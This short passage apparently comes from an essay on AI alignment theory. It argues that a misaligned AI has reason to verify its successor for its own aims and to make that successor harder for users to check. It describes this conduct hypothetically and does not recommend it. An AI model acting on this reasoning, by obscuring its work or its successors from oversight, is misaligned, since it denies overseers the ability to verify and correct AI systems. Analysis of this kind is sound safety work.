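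Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to become more reliable, since a system that makes fewer mistakes usually achieves more of what it aims for. But an AI whose aims differ from its users' has a reason to be reliable only in pursuing its own aims. It also has a reason to verify its successor to its own satisfaction, but that gives it no reason to make the successor easy for users to check. If its aims conflict with theirs, it has a reason to make checking harder.
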